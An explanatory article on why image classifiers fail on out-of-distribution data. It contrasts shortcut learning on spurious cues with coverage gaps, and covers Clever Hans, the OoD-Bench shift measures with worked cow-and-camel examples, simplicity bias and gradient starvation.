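# Shortcut learning and coverage gaps: two mechanisms of out-of-distribution failure

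## Two explanations for failure on unfamiliar data

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs using a rule that a training algorithm derives from labelled examples. Classifiers often lose accuracy on inputs from a new source. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) data because they come from a different distribution than the training data. Two explanations for the loss recur in the literature. The model may rely on something that accompanied the right answer in its training examples but does not accompany it elsewhere, or the examples may have included nothing like the new inputs.

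One classifier can fail in both ways. Suppose engineers train a network to tell cows from camels. Their training data are photographs that a person has labelled "cow" or "camel". A feature is any property of a picture that could help the network choose a label, such as the line of the animal's back or the colour of the ground. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses this example and explains that background colour is a very easy signal to use, and that relying on it barely raises the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The network will therefore probably use background colour and do badly on cows on a beach, in the simplest case answering "camel" because the ground is sandy.

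The same network may well answer "camel" again when given a line drawing of a cow in black ink on white paper. The drawing has no misleading sand, but it also has no fur, shading or colour, and every cow in the training data had all three. Training therefore never linked the network's response to such a picture with the right label.

The two errors look the same from outside. In the first, the network relied on grass rather than the animal's body shape. Body shape is an intended feature, a property that determines the right answer in new settings as well as in training. Grass is a spurious cue because it predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. A learned rule that relies on a spurious cue is a shortcut. It passes tests that resemble the training data and fails when the cue no longer predicts the answer. In the second error, the drawing falls in a coverage gap,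 a region of inputs that occurs at test time but was absent or very rare in training.

Image classifiers have failed both on photographs with unusual backgrounds and on drawings. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow on a beach, its most specific animal tag was "mammal". These three pictures illustrate the failure but are too few to measure how often it occurs. *SketchTransfer* (2019) tested how well a classifier could apply what it had learned from photographs to sketches. The best method reached 60% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing and 90% for a classifier trained on labelled sketches. The sketches therefore held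 enough information for a network to recognise them, but the photograph-trained classifier lacked labelled examples of them. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced a larger test of the same kind, with 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish the two failures by support, the set of inputs to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. This strict definition is of little use for photographs, because almost any picture has some minute chance of appearing, so they ask whether an input could *reasonably* have come from the training distribution. If every new input could have, the shift is in-support, and novelty cannot explain a model's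 failure under it. The shift is out-of-support if some inputs could not have, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to work at night.

The cow on the beach is the standard example of a shortcut, but it is also close to a coverage gap, and its classification depends on the training set. If a few of the training cows stood on sand, the new picture is in-support, and the network could have learned from those examples not to rely on the background. If none did, the picture is a missing combination, a pairing of features that appeared separately in training but never together. Formal measures of shift are meant to distinguish the two cases more exactly.

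### Why an ordinary test misses both failures

Engineers normally split their examples at random, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest, the held-out data. The two parts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) because the same process produced both and the split was random. This test catches a network that has only memorised its training pictures, because the held-out pictures are new to it.

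Testing on held-out data from the same shuffled dataset does not catch a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a cat-and-dog classifier whose data show 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cat" for any indoor picture scores 90% in training and about 90% on the held-out pictures, since shuffling leaves the same proportions in both parts. If the proportions are reversed, so that 90% of the cats are outdoors, the rule's score falls to 10%. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) still lists i.i.d. splits, which preserve the same biases on both sides, among the reasons why reliance on such cues goes unnoticed.

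Held-out accuracy does not reveal a coverage gap because it is an average over the inputs that the original source produces, and inputs the source never produces have no weight in that average. If the source contains only photographs, for example, no random split will put a drawing in the held-out set. A larger held-out set from the same source only estimates the same average more precisely.

Beery and colleagues measured how much such a test can underestimate a classifier's error on unfamiliar data. They used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at twenty sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. Both test sets contained the same species in similar overall proportions. The classifier got 19% of the pictures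 wrong at the familiar sites and 41% wrong at the new ones.

The experiment does not settle the cause. Each site has its own mix of species, so a classifier could learn to associate a certain rock with coyotes, and that association could fail at a new site. A new site also brings backgrounds, lighting and camera angles absent from the classifier's training data. Beery and colleagues tried cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. Error fell to 8% at familiar sites and just under 20% at new ones, but the relative gap grew, from 115% more error at new sites to 140% more. If reliance on the wider background were the only cause, cropping should have narrowed the gap.

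### Clever Hans

Psychologists encountered right answers reached for the wrong reasons long before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1900s, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten showed audiences in Germany a horse named Hans that seemed to add, read and keep track of the calendar, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission examined the horse in 1904 and found no trickery. *Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reported the tests that explained the performance.

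Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans was shown a card with a numeral on it, he tapped the right number in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the numeral, and in 8% if nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When they repeated each problem with the sum known, he got 29 of 31. Hans was responding to the questioner's posture and head movements. People who asked him a question leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped.

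Two of Pfungst's controls help distinguish a shortcut from a coverage gap. In one, Hans wore large blinders. He answered correctly in only 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner. The questioner also stepped into view and repeated the problem. In the 56 trials in which Hans wore the blinders but saw the questioner, he was right 89% of the time. The errors therefore came from the missing cue, not from the unfamiliarity or discomfort of the blinders, as they would have in a coverage gap. In the other control, Pfungst gave the cue deliberately. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result.

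In research on animal behaviour, Clever Hans became a warning about method. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) concludes that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. Machine learning borrowed the horse's name, but there the cue usually comes from the data rather than the experimenter. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier with excellent test accuracy on several categories, including horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset had a source tag printed in the corner, and the classifier relied heavily on it. Removing the tag from a horse picture greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A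 deep neural network trained on the same pictures hardly reacted when the tag was removed, so a spurious cue in the data does not prove that a model trained on it has learned a shortcut.

### Shortcuts among the possible rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) largely established the current use of "shortcut" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They gathered failures that researchers had studied under separate names, from texture bias in photographs to hospital markings on X-ray scans, and treated them as one phenomenon. They base their definition on a toy problem in which a small network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star sits at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right.

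Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might follow here into four classes, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' if the picture contains a white pixel" is a rule, but moons have white pixels too, so it fails on the training pictures themselves.
2. Rules that solve the training data. Some of these only fit the particular pictures in the training set and break down on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting.
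3. Rules that also solve an i.i.d. test. At least three do so in the toy problem: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended solution, here the rule that goes by shape. It alone keeps working when test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures.

A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third class but not the fourth. An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish the three successful rules, because all three give the right answer on every picture it contains. OOD pictures can distinguish them, because the pixel-counting rule fails when the size of the shapes varies at random, and the position rule fails when stars and moons are moved into each other's corners. Geirhos and colleagues made the second change when testing a standard network with three fully connected layers. The network had done very well on new pictures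 laid out like the training pictures, but it did no better than random guessing once position no longer indicated shape.

The fourth class depends on a human decision. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and nothing in the star-and-moon pictures marks shape as the right basis for an answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) shows how this depends on the task, using a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds photographed mostly in their usual habitats. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but if the task were to sort them by habitat, the background would be relevant and the shape of the bill spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), an influential proposal for training models to ignore such cues, instead defines a correlation as spurious when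 people do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past.

A harder problem is that the four classes sort rules by where they fail, not why. Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts through cues, such as grass, position or texture, and write much less about data missing from the training set. Yet a network that recognises photographed cows by their bodies, and fails on drawings because it was never trained on any, also passes the i.i.d. test and fails the OOD test. Under the definition, it has learned a shortcut, even though no cue has stopped being predictive.

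The toy problem contains a coverage gap because no star ever appeared at the top left in training. If a few had, the position rule would have made errors on the training data, and training would have tended to push the network toward using shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network could not have inferred the intended rule from its training pictures. The shortcut worked in training because pictures with stars at the top left were missing, so both explanations apply to this failure.

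Later work has not agreed on a sharper definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three definitions in use: a feature that works on i.i.d. data and fails under a shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can overturn. Their own definition compares two features and calls one a shortcut relative to the other if the model's errors follow it more closely. They then prove that, if some feature matches the true label exactly, a model that is right on some inputs and wrong on others must have a shortcut. This is too broad to help here, because the theorem holds whatever caused the errors. A network that fails only on drawings counts as having a shortcut once the inputs include drawings. Even the model's own output can count as the shortcut, since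 the errors follow it perfectly. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) offers a more useful refinement by treating the pull of a cue during training, the adoption of the shortcut rule and the failure at test time as three conditions that need not hold together.

Developers need to know which mechanism caused a failure because the two call for different remedies. If a model relies on grass to recognize cows, more photographs of cows on grass will not fix the problem. Photographs of cows on beaches might, but they will do little to help the model with line drawings. A further question is which mechanism accounts for more of the failures of the large language and vision-language models now in use. Their training data cover far more of the world than a folder of cow and camel photographs, but wide coverage does not by itself remove a misleading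 correlation.

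## Measuring whether test data break a correlation or contain something new

A developer who has both the training and test pictures can check for either kind of change before training a classifier, by counting how often each background appears in each set and how often each animal appears on it. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) turns this comparison into two numbers. Correlation shift measures how much the link between a feature and the label changes for feature values that both datasets contain. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has feature values that the other dataset lacks. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) singles out this distinction as particularly useful.

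### The two formulas

Ye and colleagues assume that the labelling rule is the same in both datasets, so a cow is labelled "cow" in each. They separate the features that determine the label, such as body shape, from those that do not, such as the ground, and use only the latter in their formulas.

Let $z$ be a value of such a feature, for instance "grass", and let $y$ be a label, for instance "cow". The letter $p$ stands for the training data and $q$ for the test data. So $p(z)$ is the share of training pictures that show grass, and $p(y \mid z)$ is the share of cows among the training pictures that show grass. The same expressions with $q$ give the shares in the test set. The set $S$ contains every value of $z$ that appears in only one of the datasets, and $T$ contains every value that appears in both. The definitions are:

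$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

For a feature with a handful of distinct values, such as the kind of ground, the integrals become sums. Diversity shift adds up the probability that each dataset gives to values missing from the other, then halves the total. Correlation shift adds up the changes in label proportions across the shared values. The square root weights each value by how common it is, so rare values contribute little. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues assume that each label is as common in training as in testing, and they resample the data where it is not.

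Suppose that half of the training pictures show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. In the test set, half of each animal's pictures have grass and half have sand. Grass and sand each appear in half of the pictures in both datasets, so the square root is 0.5 for each and nothing belongs to $S$. Cows account for 90% of the training pictures with grass but 50% of the test pictures with grass. The changes for "cow" and "camel" are therefore 0.4 each, which add up to 0.8 for grass. The total for sand is also 0.8. The correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4, and the diversity shift is 0.

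Now suppose that cows and camels are equally common on every kind of ground. Half the training pictures show grass and half show sand, while the test pictures are split equally among grass, sand and snow. Snow is the only value in $S$, and its share is 0 in training and 1/3 in testing, so the diversity shift is ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. The correlation shift is 0 because, in both datasets, cows make up half the animals on grass and half the animals on sand.

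Diversity shift, as Ye and colleagues define it, captures coverage gaps only where training examples are entirely absent, so it misses gaps where they are rare. If 1% of the training pictures in this example had shown snow, snow would belong to $T$ instead of $S$, and the diversity shift would drop from 1/6 to 0. The correlation shift would stay at 0 because the labels are still balanced. Both measures would then be 0, although a third of the test pictures show snow, which training hardly covered.

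A later version of the benchmark fixes this problem with a new formula for correlation shift, which m-Just describes in *OoD-Bench*, the code repository that accompanies the paper. The two shifts now add up to the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the test set with rare snow, that distance is about 0.13. Since the diversity shift is 0, all of it counts as correlation shift, even though no link between ground and animal has changed. The new formula also changes the correlation shift in the grass-and-sand example from 0.4 to about 0.11, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

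### Estimating the shifts from photographs

Ye and colleagues train a network to find the features that differ between the two datasets, because photographs do not come with a list of their features. The network receives equal numbers of pictures from each dataset and predicts which dataset each picture came from. One part of the network condenses a picture into eight numbers, and another part makes the prediction from those numbers and the picture's label.

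The label is necessary in the grass-and-sand example because half the pictures in each dataset show grass, so grass alone doesn't indicate which dataset a picture came from. But a cow on grass probably comes from the training set, and a cow on sand probably comes from the test set. Guessing on that basis is right 70% of the time, and no other strategy does better. Ye and colleagues prove that a network can reach the best possible accuracy only if its condensed description preserves differences of this kind. Training should therefore push the eight numbers toward describing the ground.

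Ye and colleagues then estimate how densely each dataset fills the space of these eight numbers. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at every data point and adds up the bumps, to estimate $p(z)$ from the training pictures and $q(z)$ from the test pictures. They also estimate the densities for cows and camels separately, then use Bayes' theorem to calculate the label proportions.

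Densities built from smooth bumps never fall to exactly zero, so the split between $S$ and $T$ needs thresholds. A point counts toward diversity shift if either density is below 10⁻¹², and toward correlation shift if both are above 5 × 10⁻⁴. All other points count toward neither. To approximate the integrals, the program draws 10,000 random points from the pooled data's density, divides the formula's value at each point by that density, and averages the results. The division corrects for drawing more points from crowded regions.

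The procedure works fairly well on simple images. Ye and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. They set the strength of the link between colour and label to 0.1 in training and varied it from 0.9 down to 0.1 in testing. If these settings are the proportions of a class that have a given colour, the exact correlation shifts are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which are a little low but in the right order. When the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93.

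The network-based estimate seems less reliable on real photographs. The benchmark's version of NICO, a collection of animals and vehicles in various settings, comes with counts for each setting, so anyone can apply the formula directly. Animals appear in 30 of the 820 training pictures taken on snow and in 90 of the 100 test pictures taken on snow. Beaches follow the same pattern, while forests and grass reverse it. These counts give a correlation shift of 0.86, but the network-based estimate was 0.24. In the benchmark's version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is hair colour and the cue is gender. About 6% of the men in the training portraits are blond, compared with half in the test portraits. The counts give a correlation shift of 0.44, and the estimate was 0.29. The estimate therefore ranks NICO below CelebA, although the counts give NICO roughly twice CelebA's correlation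 shift. This is probably because beaches and forests take many forms, and NICO's 4,080 pictures are too few for a network to isolate the setting cleanly.

Small samples can also inflate an estimate. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet. The two look almost identical to a person, but classifiers do worse on ImageNet-V2. Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of 0.49 between them and suggested that this helps explain the loss. m-Just lists 0.24 for the same pair after reworking the code. The estimate falls to 0.06 with the new formula and the 1,000 classes merged into 400 broader ones. The new formula barely changed the estimates for NICO and CelebA, so the merging probably explains most of the second drop. Much of the original 0.49 was probably noise, because ImageNet-V2 has only ten pictures per class, far too few to estimate a density in eight dimensions. For Camelyon, a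 set of tissue images from several hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the maximum possible value is 1.

Ye and colleagues ran the procedure on pictures from four of the camera-trap sites that Beery and colleagues had used, and found a diversity shift of 0.92 and a correlation shift of 0.00. These estimates do not settle whether the failures in the camera-trap experiment came from a shortcut or a coverage gap. Any share of the data in $S$ is unavailable to $T$, so the two shifts can never add up to more than 1, and a diversity shift of 0.92 leaves at most 0.08 for correlation shift. If a classifier fails at a new site because it relied on a rock that the site lacks, the missing rock adds to the diversity shift, even though the classifier failed because it relied on a spurious cue.

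### Starting from recorded attributes

Other researchers avoid the search for features by using datasets in which someone has already recorded them. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe each picture by a list of attributes, such as an object's shape and colour, or the hospital that made a scan. One attribute is the label. Wiles and colleagues assume that a picture of a red heart looks the same wherever it comes from, and that only the frequencies of the attributes differ between training and testing. For one label and one other attribute, those frequencies split into two factors:

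$$p(\text{label}, \text{attribute}) = p(\text{label} \mid \text{attribute}) \times p(\text{attribute})$$

A spurious correlation changes $p(\text{label} \mid \text{attribute})$. In the grass-and-sand example, the proportion of cows among pictures with grass falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while grass stays as common as before. The other two shifts change $p(\text{attribute})$. Wiles and colleagues call the shift low-data drift when some value is much rarer in training than in testing, and unseen data shift when it is absent from training. They treat absence as a special case of rarity, so 1% snow and no snow differ only in degree. Their definition of unseen data shift also requires training to include at least two values of the attribute. A network trained on pictures with both grass and sand may learn to ignore the ground, and so handle snow.

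Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give the label a factor of its own. They write $x_{\text{core}}$ for the intended features of a picture $x$ and $a$ for its other attributes, and rearrange the probability of a label as follows:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \times \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \times P(y)$$

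The fraction containing only $x_{\text{core}}$ and $y$ is assumed to stay the same between training and testing. The fraction containing $a$ measures how much more common an attribute is with this label than in general. If a picture is so blurred that the animal's shape gives no clue, then with the 90% training set, grass multiplies the probability of "cow" by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and sand multiplies it by 0.2. If the shape fully determined the label, the fraction would equal 1 for the right label, whatever the ground. In this scheme, an ideal classifier therefore gains from the background only where the intended features leave some doubt.

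Yang and colleagues derive four types of shift from the formula. Spurious correlations link an attribute to a label in training but not in testing. Attribute imbalance means that some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, and attribute generalization means that some are missing from training altogether. Class imbalance means that some labels are much rarer than others, as when a training set has twenty cows for every camel. Ye and colleagues remove class imbalance by resampling, so neither of their two numbers measures it.

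These shifts are easy to measure when a dataset records the attributes. For spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which runs from 0, when attribute and label are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. The 90% training set scores 0.53. Yang and colleagues measure both kinds of imbalance by how far the frequencies are from even, and for attribute generalization they check whether the test set contains a group that the training set lacks. Six of their twelve datasets show more than one type of shift. The dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in their usual habitats shows three. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 belong to the largest combination of bird and background and 56 to the smallest.

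The table below applies the three schemes to cows and camels. In each case, the test set has equal numbers of cows and camels on every kind of ground.

| Training set | Ye and colleagues (2021 formulas) | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of cows on grass, 90% of camels on sand | Correlation shift 0.4 | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlations |
| No snow; a third of test pictures have it | Diversity shift 1/6 | Unseen data shift | Attribute generalization |
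| 1% snow; a third of test pictures have it | Both shifts 0 | Low-data drift | Attribute imbalance |
| All cows on grass, all camels on sand | Correlation shift 0.5 | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlations and attribute generalization |

### A perfect correlation is also a missing combination

Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. Whether a test set of cows on sand only breaks this correlation or also contains something new depends on whether one counts animals and backgrounds separately or in combination.

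If we compare the datasets by background, the diversity shift is 0, because grass and sand each make up half of both datasets, and the correlation shift is ½. If we compare them by pairs of animal and background, half of the test set is new, because cows on sand and camels on grass each make up a quarter of the test pictures and none of the training pictures. The diversity shift is then ½ × (¼ + ¼) = ¼. The correlation shift is 0, because each pair includes the label, so the label proportions within a pair cannot change.

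Counting pairs extends the published definition, because Ye and colleagues restrict their formulas to features that do not determine the label, and a pair includes the animal, which does. Counting pairs shows which cells are empty in the table of animals and backgrounds, but it would be a poor general measure. With the 90% training set, all four pairs occur in both datasets, so both numbers would be 0 despite the strong correlation.

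Researchers already look for empty cells under other names. Yang and colleagues define groups by attribute and label together, so a perfect correlation counts as two types of shift in their scheme. In NICO++, a larger dataset related to NICO with 60 classes and six attributes, the smallest group has no training images. *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations* describes experiments that train a network on some combinations of object category with orientation or lighting and test it on combinations left out of training.

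The ambiguity also affects the network-based estimates. Ye and colleagues concede that their eight numbers may mix properties of the animal with properties of the ground. They argue that this mixing does no harm because the properties that determine the label occur in both datasets and go with the same labels in both. That is true of each property by itself, but a learned feature that responds only to cows on sand would have almost no density in the training data and would count toward diversity shift. When the correlation is perfect, the result could therefore depend on how the network encodes the pictures.

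Whether a cell is empty can depend on chance. If one cow in a thousand stands on sand where the photographers work, a training set of 1,000 cows has a 37% chance of including none on sand. If it includes none and all the training camels are on sand, adding one picture of a cow on sand would halve the diversity shift for pairs, from about ¼ to about ⅛, but would hardly change the correlation shift for backgrounds.

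Statisticians' older distinction between covariate shift and concept shift has the same difficulty. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, and concept shift is a change in how likely each label is for a given input. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the two datasets have different supports. For example, if the training data included no cows on sand, they don't determine how likely the label "cow" is for such a picture. Any probability is consistent with the data, so the measured concept shift can be anything.

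Chen and Xia address this by matching test pictures with similar training pictures and comparing the labels within each match. They use optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total distance, and add a small term that guarantees a unique solution. This always gives a value for concept shift, but when the correlation is perfect, the value depends on what counts as similar. If the distance depends mostly on the ground, the method matches cows on sand with camels on sand, so labels disagree for half of the test set and the concept shift is about 0.5. If the distance depends mostly on the animal, the method matches cows on sand with cows on grass, and the concept shift is close to 0. Chen and Xia allow distances between either raw inputs or a network's internal representations, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

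Their own results raise the same doubt. They trained a model on 60 enzyme families to predict how mutations change the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, then tested it on 120 other families. They attribute the poor results to a large concept shift between families. But they match each enzyme from a new family with the training enzymes closest to it in a description of only 20 numbers. If the matched enzymes' temperatures differ from the new enzyme's, the comparison can't show whether the rule relating enzymes to temperatures has changed or the training data simply didn't cover that family.

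### One dataset, different models

All of these measures compare datasets, not the classifiers whose failures need explaining. (The OoD-Bench procedure does use a network, but only to sort pictures by source.) Only one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' two classifiers relied heavily on the source tag in the horse pictures, yet a test set without the tags has the same correlation shift for both. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift does not indicate how hard a test set is, and use it instead to predict which training methods are likely to help.

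The results also depend on which features are measured. If time of day were the only attribute recorded for the cow and camel pictures, and it did not vary, every measure would show no shift, however much the ground had changed. It is also unclear what counts as training data when a model learns from more than one dataset. Most image classifiers in the OoD-Bench experiments had been pretrained on ImageNet before Ye and colleagues trained them further, so a feature missing from the later training set could have appeared in ImageNet. Ye and colleagues trained the classifiers for NICO from scratch because its animals and vehicles largely overlap with ImageNet's classes.

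A large correlation shift means that a shortcut was available in the training data and would fail on the test data. Whether a network uses the shortcut depends on how it learns and on how easily it can learn the spurious cue compared with the intended feature.

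## Why training favours spurious cues

The simplest explanation for a shortcut is that the spurious cue predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the training examples, and that average does not show which features will stay reliable outside the training data. Networks also rely on spurious cues when the intended feature always predicts the label correctly, which is harder to explain.

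### When the cue is the better predictor

Hongmin Li solves the first case exactly in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*. Each example has a label and two features, an intended feature and a spurious cue, all of which are either +1 or −1. The intended feature agrees with the label equally often in every data source, but the cue's agreement varies between sources. Li describes each feature by its correlation with the label, which here is the share of examples in which the two agree minus the share in which they disagree. A correlation of 0.55 means they agree in 77.5% of examples and disagree in 22.5%.

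In Li's numerical example, the intended feature has a correlation of 0.55 with the label, and the cue has an average correlation of 0.80 across the training sources. A rule that follows the cue gets 10% of the training examples wrong, compared with 22.5% for a rule that follows the intended feature. The two features make independent errors, so they disagree on 28% of the examples, and the cue is right in 72% of those. No rule based on these two features is therefore more accurate on the training data than the shortcut of following the cue alone.

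Li proves that logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, learns the shortcut whenever the cue's average training correlation exceeds that of the intended feature. The proof adds a small penalty on large weights. More data from the same sources makes this outcome more certain. If a learner picks between the shortcut and the intended rule by choosing the one that makes fewer training errors, it has at least a 99% chance of picking the shortcut with 600 examples.

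For the shortcut to fail at test time, the cue's correlation in the test source must also be lower than 0.55. If it is −0.30, the shortcut errs on 65% of cases, which is worse than guessing. If it is 0.70, the shortcut errs on only 15%, compared with 22.5% for the intended feature. The training data and the classifier are the same in both cases, so showing that a classifier uses a cue does not show that it will fail. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between reliance on a cue and test error, which implies that the cue can improve performance on data like the training data.

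The outcome is different if the intended feature is always right. Li proves that logistic regression then still gives the cue some weight, but less than it gives the intended feature, and makes no errors on any test source. Something must be missing from this model, because networks trained on pictures of cows and camels do rely on the background, even though an animal's body shape determines its label almost perfectly.

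### Simplicity bias

One possible explanation is that some features are harder to learn than others. In Li's model, each feature is a single number whose sign indicates the label, whereas a real network has to work out an animal's shape from thousands of pixels, which is much harder than detecting the colour of the ground.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If all positive examples have a feature value above zero and all negative examples have a value below it, one threshold separates them. If the two classes occupy five alternating bands of values, separating them takes four thresholds, so the feature is more complex, although both kinds of feature can predict the label perfectly.

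Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature, which separates the classes at a single threshold, and 49 complex features, which separate them into alternating bands. Any one of these features was enough to predict the label. After training networks on this dataset, they shuffled either the simple feature or all 49 complex features among the examples, which broke the link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the complex features left the predictions unchanged. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was removed from the dataset.

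The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above each photograph of a car and a handwritten one above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles.

In these experiments the simple feature was at least as reliable as the complex ones. Shah and colleagues then added noise so that the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every banded feature still predicted it perfectly. Small networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search over training settings. This is a stronger bias than Li's threshold describes, because under that threshold the learner follows the more reliable feature. The networks scored between 98% and almost 100%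 on their training data, so they must have fitted many of the noisy examples individually, without learning the bands that would have predicted their labels.

It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious cues are simple, and the features in their datasets are cleanly separated. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated the bias on semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there. They give a general definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

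Simplicity bias can also do harm where there is no obvious cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups even with balanced data, when one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's. An accuracy gap between groups is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns, but doesn't explain why it fails to learn the others when it has the capacity. Part of the reason is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise. With two classes, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. Suppose an untrained network gives "cow" a probability of 50% for a picture of a cow on grass. Once the network has learned to use grass, that probability rises to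 99%, and the probability of the wrong class falls from 50% to 1%. The picture then has one-fiftieth of its original influence, so it does much less to help the network learn to use the cow's body too.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let $z_2^*$ be the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

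$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening the first lowers the final response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens with two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples. The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks.

They illustrate the problem with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can reduce its training error to zero either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, no training error remains to make it learn chess, even though the book contains everything it needs to do so. They think the harm comes from the failure to learn chess, not from learning the arrows.

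Their best-known test, a version of Colored MNIST in which the network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, is less conclusive than it looks. Colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. ERM scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in testing, whereas a network trained and tested on grey digits scored 73.0% in testing. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicts about 85% in training. Li's threshold is enough to explain why ERM relies on colour here.

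Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a second network with a penalty on large outputs, which in their theory stops the learning of one feature from suppressing the learning of another. When they removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. On pictures with both digits and reversed colours, the penalised network scored about 67% and the ordinary one about 24%, so the penalised network had also learned to use shape. But they used the test set to help choose the strength of the penalty, so the reported improvement is probably too large.

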